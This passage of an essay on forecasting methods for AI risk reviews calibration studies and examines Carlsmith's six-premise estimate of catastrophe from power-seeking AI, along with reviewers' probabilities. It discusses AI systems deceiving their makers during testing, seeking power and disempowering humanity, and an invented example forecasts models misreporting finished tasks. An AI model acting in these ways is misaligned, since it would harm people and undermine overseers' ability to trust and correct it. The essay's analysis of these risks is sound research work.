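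The analysis covers 68 people, because five others left out probabilities or misused the scale. Their calibration was clearly better with the table, though some overconfidence remained, mostly in answers to which they gave 90% or more. *Known Unknowns*, a later study of the same problem by Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, reports that they also got more answers right with the table, 69.7% compared with 62.9%.

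The second experiment tested which part of the table mattered. Its 200 volunteers answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. For another 30, they chose an answer and wrote one or two reasons before giving a probability. One group of 66 wrote the best reason supporting their choice, another 66 wrote the best reason contradicting it, and the remaining 68 wrote one of each.

Writing a contradicting reason significantly improved calibration, though less than the full table had. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, and writing one of each helped slightly, but not to a statistically significant degree. People found contradicting reasons hard to produce, and 11 of the 66 wrote only or mostly supporting ones despite their instructions. The main analysis excluded these 11, but the effect of contradicting reasons was still significant with them included. Calibration also did not change over the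 first three sets of ten questions, so practice probably doesn't explain why people did better with the table, which had always come second.

Koriat and colleagues think writing down a supporting reason has no effect because people already have one in mind when they judge how sure they are. The lack of effect also counts against the idea that writing reasons helps just by making people work harder, since people who wrote supporting reasons had to work too.

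The result for the group that wrote one of each is harder to explain. If a supporting reason does nothing and a contradicting reason helps, the two together should have helped. But this group's contradicting reasons were seldom independent of the supporting ones, and often only qualified them or questioned whether they were true. The order might also have mattered, because people in the first experiment had listed their reasons before choosing. The researchers therefore asked another 44 people to write one reason for each answer before choosing. Calibration did not improve, although some of them may have silently chosen an answer before writing. The researchers say they don't fully understand this. Their best guess is that even one supporting reason is enough to bias people unless they also look for every contrary reason they can find.

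The strength ratings from the first experiment suggest that people hardly used the contrary reasons they wrote down. People were more confident when their first reason for the chosen answer was stronger (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship) and, to a lesser extent, when their first reason against the rejected answer was stronger (0.39). Their confidence was essentially unrelated to the strength of their first reason for the rejected answer (0.00) or their first reason against the chosen answer (−0.02).

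Koriat and colleagues suggest that the table helped because having to write contrary reasons lowered people's confidence in general, even though they still ranked their answers by the supporting evidence. On that account, the table lowers confidence in every answer more than it helps people weigh the evidence, so filling one in for a forecast doesn't guarantee that the forecaster has weighed the reasons in it.

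### Later tests

Other researchers have had difficulty reproducing the improvement. Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, cite examples from 1982 and 1992. They also describe a dispute about whether there is any bias to correct. If researchers pick unusually tricky quiz questions, ordinary people will look overconfident. People will also look overconfident if their sense of certainty is accurate but they report it with random error, because the highest numbers they give will tend to be ones the error pushed up. A review from 2000 concluded that these two causes together were enough to explain the overconfidence in the existing data.

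Sieck and colleagues still think a bias contributes. In their model, people sense which answer is more familiar, search their memory for an explanation of why it is true, and base their confidence on how good that explanation seems. They barely consider the other answer. To counteract this, the researchers had people judge each answer separately, as if it were the only one they had seen, and give it a probability from 0% to 100%. Both confidence and overconfidence fell in two experiments.

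Walters and colleagues suspected that people also neglect what they don't know. They gave 254 students a quiz with four answers to choose from for each question. One group wrote two reasons supporting answers they had rejected. Another listed two things they didn't know that would have helped them choose, such as what kind of car a Lancer is, for a question about engine sizes.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
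|---|---|---|---|
| No extra task | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Two reasons for rejected answers | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Two missing facts | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

People who wrote contrary reasons got more answers right but were no less confident, and the fall in their overconfidence just missed statistical significance. People who listed missing facts became less confident, and their overconfidence fell significantly.

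A further experiment with 250 adults used two-answer questions drawn at random from a very large pool, which meets the complaint about tricky questions. Considering contrary reasons reduced overconfidence from 4.5 to 3.4 points, a change that could easily be chance. Considering missing facts reduced it from 5.5 to 0.8 points. With this second method, overconfidence fell from 15.3 to 6.8 points in topics where people had been overconfident to begin with, such as the calories in food, and hardly changed in the others. Lowering confidence mainly where it is too high would be an advantage, because a method that lowers everyone's confidence equally makes well-calibrated people underconfident. But the evidence for this difference between topics is borderline, and the two methods did not differ significantly in how much they reduced overconfidence.

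Listing missing facts also has a limit, because people can only list facts they know to look for. The researchers illustrate this with the question of whether Iraq had nuclear weapons. An analyst who forgot to consider enriched uranium may remember it when asked what is missing, but that question won't help someone who doesn't know that such weapons need uranium. For forecasts about AI in 2100, even experts may not know which facts they are missing.

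### Lawyers predicting their own cases

Lawyers care about winning their cases more than most quiz contestants care which answer is true. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), asked 481 American lawyers to choose a case they expected to go to trial within a year. Each stated the least they would count as a win and gave the probability of achieving it. Before 212 of them gave the probability, the researchers asked them for reasons why they might fail.

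Asking lawyers for reasons they might fail made no difference to their confidence. Those who were asked and those who weren't both put their chance of achieving their goals at 64.3% on average, and about 57% of the lawyers achieved them. Among lawyers who gave more than 60%, the two groups were about equally overconfident. Eighteen lawyers declined to name any reason they might fail. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were no better calibrated than the rest.

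The one exception was among lawyers who gave their case less than a 45% chance. Those who had listed reasons were well calibrated, while the others won much more often than they had predicted. However, this comparison includes only 65 lawyers, and the average estimates in the two groups were almost the same (27.8% and 26.4%). The groups differed mainly in how their cases turned out, which may have been luck.

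Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite two similar failures. In a 1996 study, arguments against the chosen answer did not affect calibration, and in a 2000 study, imagining pessimistic scenarios did not make people less optimistic in their personal predictions. But in earlier experiments with simulated lawsuits, people became less biased when they considered the weaknesses of their assigned side. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers with real cases resist the exercise because they have more invested in the outcome. Lawyers can also influence the result, and may overestimate their influence.

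Both explanations could apply to AI. Someone who has spent ten years building AI systems, or warning about them, has more in common with the lawyers than with the quiz contestants. A developer forecasting whether it will keep control of its own systems may also overestimate its influence. The lawyers' discouraging results are therefore a better guide than the quiz results to how much writing down contrary reasons would help these forecasters.

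### When thinking about reasons does harm

Building a case can also change a forecaster's probability without adding any evidence. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite studies from 1978 and 1985 in which imagining an event made people think it more likely. In a 1984 study they also cite, people's probabilities depended on which side of the question they had considered first. Someone who has constructed one scenario may find it harder to construct an incompatible one.

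A forecaster who writes ten pages on how an AI system could escape its developer's control may therefore end up with a higher probability just because the story is now vivid. Someone who writes ten pages on how regulators would catch the problem in time could likewise end up with a lower one. But the effect can also be useful. Koriat and colleagues mention an experiment on hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was predictable. People became much less prone to it after writing a short explanation of how an event that did not happen could have happened.

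Sports predictions provide the most direct evidence that writing down reasons can make forecasts worse. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a book about predicting US college basketball, describes a 1999 experiment by Halberstadt and Levine. Self-described basketball experts predicted the winners of tournament games. One group listed three reasons for each prediction and picked 65.2% of the winners. The other group relied on gut feelings instead of analysis and picked 70.4%. The betting market's favourites won 78.1% of the games.

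Halberstadt and Levine suggested that listing reasons brings specific knowledge to mind, which leads people to neglect the base rate, in this case how well each team had been playing. The same chapter describes a study in which the people who knew most about basketball made the worst predictions, apparently because they too neglected base rates. Another suggested explanation is that experts pick winners by a practised skill, like riding a bicycle, and thinking about it gets in the way.

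This finding hasn't held up well. Langbehn's master's thesis, *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy* (2023), reports five experiments on sports forecasts. Gut feelings did not make people more accurate or more confident in any of them. The original experiment also measured only how often people picked the winner and did not collect probabilities, so it can't show whether giving reasons harms calibration.

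There is much more data on a related problem. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) describes 19 experiments with 10,895 participants and 724 professional games. People who first predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting which team would win. The experiments ruled out fatigue, inattention and thinking too hard as the cause. Participants predicted details rather than giving reasons, but rationales about AI are often full of details, some of which have little to do with the event being forecast.

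Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found similar harm in people's preferences. They compared 49 students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. The students who analysed why they liked each jam agreed with the experts less than the students who didn't. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every feature of every course, and both groups made choices further from expert opinion than the students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, while considering every feature makes the options look more alike.

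A student who disagrees with an expert about jam isn't necessarily wrong, though. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that thinking about reasons might leave people with better-informed attitudes than they had before. They assume that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences, which is plausible for jam because people have eaten a lot of it. Nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes, so there is less reason to trust a gut feeling about them. Langbehn also notes that most of the evidence for gut feelings comes from subjective judgments, and that analysis has usually done better on questions with a verifiable answer.

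### Having to answer for a forecast

People often write down their reasons because someone else will ask for them. Psychologists study this as accountability, which the US National Academies define by who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. In an interview with Beck (2017), Philip Tetlock said that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good". For example, according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, which summarizes a 1985 paper by Tetlock, people who know what their audience expects try to meet those expectations instead of trying to be accurate.

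Writers on AI risk usually know what their readers think. A researcher whose colleagues all put the chance of catastrophe above 10% knows which reasons they would find sensible, and one whose employer sells AI systems knows which reasons the employer would. Drafting the reasons before learning the readers' views would probably help, as would writing for readers known to disagree with each other, since such readers have no single view to conform to.

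What forecasters have to answer for also matters. Chang, Atanasov, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, during the fourth year of the IARPA tournament. After 1,850 people had the same 90-minute training, the researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, for their reasoning, or for both equally. For ten months, the participants forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date.

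Half of the reasoning score depended on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, about 11 of whom rated each written justification on how useful it was and how well it applied the training.

| What the group answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
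|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.139 |
| Both equally | 0.149 |
| Reasoning | 0.165 |

(These are again half the published figures.) The people held accountable only for their reasoning did worst, and the gap widened over the ten months. The researchers had expected this, and argue that people who must defend their methods tend to stick to standard practice, while people who must get the answer right are free to find out which other methods work. Still, the justifications from the group accountable only for reasoning did more to improve the accuracy of the people who read them.

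A separate comparison suggests that forecasters do much better when they are accountable for accuracy than when they are accountable for nothing, with Brier scores of 0.141 and 0.206. But the group accountable for nothing came from a pool with looser entry requirements than the main experiment, and it received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the difference, since another group accountable for accuracy did just as well without it, but the lack of feedback might. Chang and colleagues also point out that they could test only one version of each kind of accountability, and that a better scheme for judging reasoning might have produced better results.

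These results don't show that writing justifications makes people less accurate, because everyone in the main experiment could write them and only the rewards differed. A forecaster can't be held accountable for the accuracy of a forecast about 2100. She can be held accountable for her reasoning, or for the accuracy of her forecasts about the next few years, and this experiment suggests doing both.

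### From quizzes to forecasts for 2100

On a quiz where each question has two possible answers, an overconfident person gives probabilities too far from 50%, and a successful exercise moves them back towards it. No one knows whether forecasts of AI catastrophe are too far from 50%, or how to correct them if they are. In the second experiment by Walters and colleagues, listing missing facts reduced average confidence from 67.8% to 62.8%. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% is 99.9% confident that there won't be one, and she could apply the same correction in two ways. If she takes five percentage points off her confidence, the chance of catastrophe becomes 5.1%. If she instead reduces her odds against a catastrophe by the same factor as the quiz takers did, it becomes about 0.12%. The two results differ by a factor of about 40, and she can't determine from the quiz which is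 right.

It isn't clear which reasons count as contrary. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% thinks that no catastrophe is the likelier outcome, so in the quiz her contrary reasons would be reasons to expect a catastrophe. But compared with a colleague who puts it at 0.1%, she is the more worried one, and the reasons she has neglected are probably reasons not to expect a catastrophe. She needs to ask both why her number might be too high and why it might be too low.

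Writing down contrary reasons may also have less effect on people who already know them. A student who writes down why the Sabines might have been Indian is probably considering it for the first time. The specialists and superforecasters in the existential-risk tournament already knew each other's arguments well, so writing them out probably would not have a large effect, although people may take an objection more seriously when they have to put it in their own words.

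Writing down supporting reasons gave the quiz takers no better idea of whether they were right. This seems the safest result to apply to forecasts about AI risk, since nothing about a longer time horizon makes the exercise more likely to help. A forecaster who has written five pages in support of her view therefore has no grounds for being more confident in it than when she started, unless she found new evidence. The benefit of contrary reasons is less certain, but spending an hour looking for them takes little time compared with most research on AI risk.

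### A procedure and an example

The experiments suggest the following procedure. Its parts come from different studies, and none of them tested the whole.

1. Write down the claim and its resolution criteria, but no probability. If you already have a number in mind, as most people who work on AI risk do, record it somewhere else so that you can see later whether it changed.
2. Decide which way you lean, and list every reason you can find why you might be wrong. Each one should stand on its own. "The trend I rely on may not continue" only qualifies a supporting reason.
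3. List the reasons for your view, and then any missing facts that would help you decide.
4. Rate the strength of each reason from 1 to 7 and note where it comes from, including whether you have checked it.
5. Consider each outcome separately, as if it were the only one, and give it a probability. Then settle on your forecast.

The fictional forecaster in the previous section gave a 35% chance to the example claim that the 2028 model's share of misreports will be at least two percentage points higher than the 2026 model's on the same tasks. She thinks the claim is probably false, so she starts with reasons it might come true. Everything in the table is also invented.

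| Reason | Suggests the claim is | Strength | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2028 model may write longer reports, and a single false statement is enough to count against it | True | 5 | Her own reading of the resolution criteria; the length of future reports is a guess |
| Training that rewards finished tasks may also reward convincing claims to have finished them | True | 4 | Summaries of research; she hasn't read the papers |
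| The measured share could rise by two points through luck | True | 1 | Her calculation: at most about a 3% chance if both models' true rate is 6% |
| The developer will train its models to report failures honestly | False | 6 | Two of the developer's evaluations, read closely; research on such training, only skimmed |
| A more capable model will fail fewer tasks, so it will have fewer failures to misreport | False | 3 | Her own inference; some of the tasks are impossible, so failures won't disappear |
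| If the 2026 share is 6%, it has to rise by a third | False | 3 | Arithmetic; nobody has measured the 2026 share yet |
| Missing fact: how the developer will balance honest reports against finished tasks in training | Either | – | Not public |
| Missing fact: how many false statements concern tasks that the model failed | Either | – | The two evaluations don't say |

The ratings are more useful for showing a reader which reasons she relies on most than for calculating a probability. The reasons for "true" total 10 and the reasons for "false" total 12, which would give a probability of 10/22, or about 45%. But if she split the reason about honest training into two reasons with a strength of 5 each, the total for "false" would rise to 16 and the probability would fall to 38%, without any new evidence.

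For the last step, she considers only how a rise of at least two points could happen and puts its probability at 40%. She then considers only how the opposite outcome could happen and puts its probability at 75%. These add up to 115% instead of 100%, so at least one is too high. She divides 40 by 115, which gives about 35% for the rise. This method is rough, and she could reasonably have settled a few points higher or lower.

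The contrary reason about longer reports reveals a problem with the claim itself. Suppose that each statement in a report has a 0.3% chance of being false, independently of the others. A report with 20 statements has about a 5.8% chance of containing at least one false statement, and a report with 30 has about an 8.6% chance. A 2028 model that is as honest per statement as the 2026 model would therefore make the claim true just by writing reports that are 50% longer. If the forecaster is interested in honesty, she should change the measure to false statements per hundred before anyone runs the evaluation, and then forecast the new claim from scratch.

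## Breaking a forecast into premises with probabilities

A forecaster can break a forecast into premises, which are steps of an argument stated so that each can have its own probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that every step holds, whereas adding up the strengths of listed reasons doesn't give a usable probability. Readers can then find the step they disagree with and put in their own number. The main worry about the method is that it may bias the answer, usually downwards.

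### Multiplying conditional probabilities

The probability of each premise has to be conditional on the earlier premises being true. For three premises, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where "|" means "given that". This is the chain rule of probability.

Suppose half of all days are stormy. Two trains each run late on 90% of stormy days and 10% of calm ones, and their delays are otherwise unrelated. Each train is therefore late on half of all days. When the first train is late there is probably a storm, so the second is late on 82% of those days. Both are late on 50% × 82% = 41% of all days, not the 25% you would get by multiplying 50% by 50%.

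### Carlsmith's argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used the chain rule of probability to estimate the risk of one kind of existential catastrophe by 2070. He worries that AI systems with the wrong objectives would try to gain power over people, because power helps with almost any objective. He calls the systems that could do this APS systems. They have advanced capability, meaning that they beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also plan, and they are strategically aware, meaning that they understand what having power over people would let them do. Each of his premises assumes the ones before it.

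1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070: 65%. This is his own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs, which might come from a timeline simulation.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%. His main doubt is that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the same work.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%. He expects competition to tempt some developers to take risks, but he also expects testing to reveal many problems unless the systems actively deceive their makers.
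4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total: 65%. Smaller accidents might prompt people to fix the problem first.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%. He notes that a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

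The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. He calls the estimate highly unstable and says the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. He gives numbers mainly because he thinks people can disagree more productively about them than about a phrase like "significant risk."

The product is sensitive to small changes in the premises' probabilities. Lowering each one by 10 points reduces the product to about 1.6%, and raising each by 10 points, with the last capped at 100%, increases it to about 13%. So two readers who are both within 10 points of Carlsmith on every premise can still differ by a factor of eight in their totals. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with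 his mood and whatever he has been thinking about.

A 10-point change also matters more for a premise with a low probability. Lowering only premise 3 from 40% to 30% cuts the overall probability by a quarter, while lowering only premise 6 from 95% to 85% cuts it by about a tenth. A reader with limited time should therefore usually start with premises 3 and 5.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without new numbers for the premises. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 80% would be enough to produce that, and would mean he had become much less confident that society could contain a disaster. Raising premise 1 to 85% and premise 3 to 60% would also be enough, and would mean he expected APS systems sooner and thought them harder to make safe. A reader can't tell from the new total which of these changes, if either, he made.

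### Other people's numbers for the same premises

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, asked others to review the argument and give their own probabilities. It also paid Good Judgment to collect forecasts from 21 superforecasters, according to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters worked alone, then questioned each other on a shared platform, and made their last updates in May 2023.

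One of the reviewers was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives probabilities for the six premises that he chose quickly and thinks come out too low.

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 | Soares |
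|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity is disempowered | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |
| Overall probability they gave | 5% | 1% | Over 77% |

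The superforecasters' overall estimate was lower than Carlsmith's, but they gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than he did. Those probabilities multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. After premise 4 the two are close, as their numbers imply about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage and his imply 13.5%. Almost all of the remaining disagreement is about whether damage on that scale would lead to humanity losing control for good, and whether losing control would be an existential catastrophe.

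Carlsmith points out in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the last of these questions is largely a matter of ethics. A good forecasting record gives little reason to defer to someone on ethics. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for premise 6 with his 95% raises the product of their probabilities only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so premise 5 accounts for more of the gap.

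The superforecasters' overall probability of 1% is five times the product of their median probabilities for the premises. Such a gap can arise even if everyone multiplied correctly. Suppose three people assign probabilities to two premises. The first gives 20% and 20%, the second 20% and 90%, and the third 90% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and those medians multiply to 4%. But the median of the three people's own products (4%, 18% and 18%) is 18%. The medians in a table may therefore form an argument that no single forecaster would accept.

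Changing the question also changed the forecasters' answers. They gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, although they had given 80% for APS systems by the same year. Carlsmith says the two definitions differ enough for both answers to be possible, but he leaves open whether the difference justifies so large a gap.

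He lowered his own estimate only a little in response. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such distant questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. But he accepts that he had to lower his estimate somewhat if higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made him more confident.

Soares disagrees with Carlsmith mainly on premises 3, 4 and 5. He thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so the world probably won't get a warning of that size. He also expects society to waste any warning it does get, and cites Covid-19, which he says did about $10 trillion of damage without ending risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents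 at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He also said he was thinking of revising premise 5, because a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment may occur together more often than his 40% implies.

Another reviewer's probabilities for the six premises multiplied to 30%. All of these estimates are three or more years old, and anyone using them now should at least reconsider premise 1.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

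Some sceptics distrust long arguments because every extra step is another chance to be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, instead thinks that breaking a forecast into many steps makes it look less likely than it is, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his three reasons. People don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have come true. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough steps.

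Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver based his estimates for the later stages on his existing view of Trump. If Trump had already won the early contests, Silver would have had to rate his chances in the rest much higher.

His other example is Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional, and that the only other route he took seriously, physically repairing the body, had less than a 0.1% chance. He wasn't looking for a low answer, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up. But he concedes that it is hard to imagine having seen the earlier steps happen. He also admits that the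 first version of his model had so many categories for unknown problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman thinks the method usually helps. Businesses often multiply the conversion rates for each step to estimate how many potential customers will buy something, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. That is a favourable case, though, because a business can measure each rate. Kaufman points out that Yudkowsky gives only two examples of the method failing, and asks for more examples of it failing or working.

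Soares applies the complaint about middling probabilities to Carlsmith. Someone who gives each premise about 50% will end up near 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three. Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5% is mostly a product of this tendency. Soares's own estimate shows a mild version of the effect, since it was 69% with six premises and 77% with three (85% × 95% × 95%).

Carlsmith's three-premise version gives nearly the same answer as his longer one: its probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% also multiply to about 5%. This is weak evidence that he avoided the problem, because he wrote the short version after the long one and tried to keep the two consistent. A habit of choosing middling numbers can't fully explain the superforecasters' low overall probability, since their median for premise 5 was 5%.

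Carlsmith replies that some claims do need many steps. His example is someone being struck by lightning while a shark eats them, shortly after winning the lottery. A forecaster who estimates the probability of that without splitting it into steps may overlook how much has to happen. If one underlying cause connects the steps, Carlsmith recommends making that cause a premise. In the Trump example, the premise might be that Trump is a very effective campaigner.

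The same could be done for AI, using the competence of governments and companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have an even chance of being competent. If they are, premise 4 has a probability of 40% and premise 5 has 10%. If they aren't, the figures are 90% and 70%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's, and multiply to 26%. But the chance that both premises hold is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 33.5%, because a trillion dollars of damage would be evidence that the people in charge aren't competent. In this example, with the other premises unchanged, the total rises from 5.1% to 6.6%, which is still far below Soares's numbers.

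### Adding the other routes

Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky that a catastrophe could happen without all the premises being true, so the product of his probabilities is a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe. For example, researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. His three-premise version covers such cases because it has no premise about incentives. Multiplying the probabilities of premises 2 and 3 in the long version gives 32%, while he gives the corresponding premise in the short version 35%. The three-point difference implies that he sees about a 15% chance, if incentives are weak, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would want to deploy.

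A list of premises can also lead people to picture one AI system made by one company. The reviewer who arrived at 30% objected that the world is safe only if nobody deploys a system that takes over. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%.

But listing routes has its own bias. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that when people judge the probability of each part of a category separately, their probabilities for the parts often add up to more than their probability for the whole. For example, people's probabilities for death from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes add up to more than their probability for death from "natural causes". Psychologists call dividing a category this way "unpacking".

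*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* applies the same idea to arguments with many alternative routes. Suppose ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe each have a true probability of 0.5%, for a total of 5%. Someone who finds 0.5% uncomfortably precise and assigns 2% to each route will get a total of 20%. A writer can therefore make catastrophe look unlikely by dividing one route into many steps, or likely by dividing the whole risk into many routes, while each individual number still looks reasonable.

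### When safety needs every step

Carlsmith also restated his argument as a list of ways for things to go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objects that this leaves the structure unchanged, because catastrophe still requires every step to go wrong. He proposes an argument in which survival has many requirements instead. He suggests that to survive to 2070, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes the problem seriously. Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, though Soares doesn't endorse these numbers.

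If a person gives 50% to every step, the choice of structure determines the answer.

| Number of steps, each at 50% | Chance of catastrophe if it needs every step | Chance of catastrophe if safety needs every step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Carlsmith found the survival version helpful, but doubted that humanity needs all three conditions. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity had a 40% chance of surviving without all three, and was certain to survive with them, its overall chance of survival would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 40% = 53.5%, more than twice the original 22.5%.

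His own premises don't face this objection, because together they are enough for a catastrophe even if some of them aren't necessary. Any routes to catastrophe they leave out can only add to his 5%. The survival figure of 22.5% is an upper limit only if all three conditions are necessary. Soares's version is therefore useful for finding neglected dangers, but not for calculating a probability unless someone can show that the conditions are necessary.

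Safety engineers often use a "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens only if every layer of protection fails. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a similar model for AI and argues that if we have no reason to favour either outcome at any layer, the way the layers relate to each other makes the chance of doom higher than it first appears.

### Distributions instead of single numbers

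Forecasters are often unsure what probability to give a premise, and could put a distribution on it instead of a single number. Bates does this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest about the future of AI. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%. He argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

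As a simplified example, suppose a forecaster thinks each of six premises is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 80%, independently of the others. The average for each premise is 50%, so the average of the product is 1.6%. But the product is 0.4% or less in about two-thirds of the possible combinations, and its geometric mean is also 0.4%. Most of the 1.6% comes from the few combinations in which nearly every premise has a probability of 80%.

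The objection concerns which of these figures is the forecaster's probability. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* asked what could justify treating a geometric mean over possible worlds as a subjective probability. Another replied that the geometric mean of odds is a good default for combining forecasts from equally informed people, with some exceptions. But one person who is unsure which of several worlds she lives in isn't combining other people's forecasts. To decide whether to take a bet on catastrophe, she needs the ordinary average, 1.6%. When the premises are independent, she would get the same figure by multiplying each premise's average probability, so using distributions doesn't lower her estimate of the risk.

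Research may be worth paying for if it could reveal whether the risk is 0.01% or 26%, and Bates wants funders to spend more on finding out. But the combined probability depends heavily on treating the premises as independent. If one hidden factor is equally likely to set all six premises to 20% or all six to 80%, the average product is 13%, about eight times the 1.6% they would give if they varied independently. Carlsmith noticed a related problem when he sampled from ranges for his own premises. Sampling narrowed the spread of totals but missed some of the correlations.

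### Checking the result

A forecaster can guard against most of these errors with four checks. One is to state each premise along with everything it assumes. For example, she should ask how likely AI is to cause a trillion dollars of damage if developers can build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find safe ones much harder to build, not just how likely the damage is. She can also write down what she would have learned about the world by then. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to claims that researchers can study separately, such as whether some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployed. These claims differ from his premises, so evidence for a claim doesn't automatically support the premise it's matched to.

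She should then add a single line for catastrophes that don't fit the premises, because a few categories for unknown problems can quickly add up, as Kaufman's 75% shows. If her product is 5% and she assigns 2% to the other routes, she should report 7% and say where the extra two percentage points come from.

The third check is to argue for the opposite conclusion. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe means being 95% confident that there won't be one, which the commenter called "an awful lot of confidence". The forecaster can list what would have to go right for people to survive and separately estimate the chance of survival from that list. If she gets 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival, 72.5% is unaccounted for. She has either left out ways one of the outcomes could happen or treated something as necessary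 when it isn't.

Finally, she should compare the product with a direct estimate, preferably one she wrote down before multiplying. Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether the two differed significantly and in which direction. Neither figure is automatically better, but a large difference can show where to look for a mistake. Suppose she accepts Carlsmith's first four numbers and directly estimates a 20% chance of catastrophe. Those four multiply to only 13.5%, so the product can't reach 20% even if she gives the last two premises 100%. She has to raise one of the first four, find at least 6.5 points of risk outside the premises, or lower her direct estimate.

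## Building a model that others can inspect

A forecast of AI progress, like the one in Carlsmith's first premise, can come from a quantitative model, which is a set of equations that turns inputs such as the growth of computing power into a date or a probability. A critic who thinks an input is wrong can change it and see how much the forecast changes, which they can't do with a prose argument.

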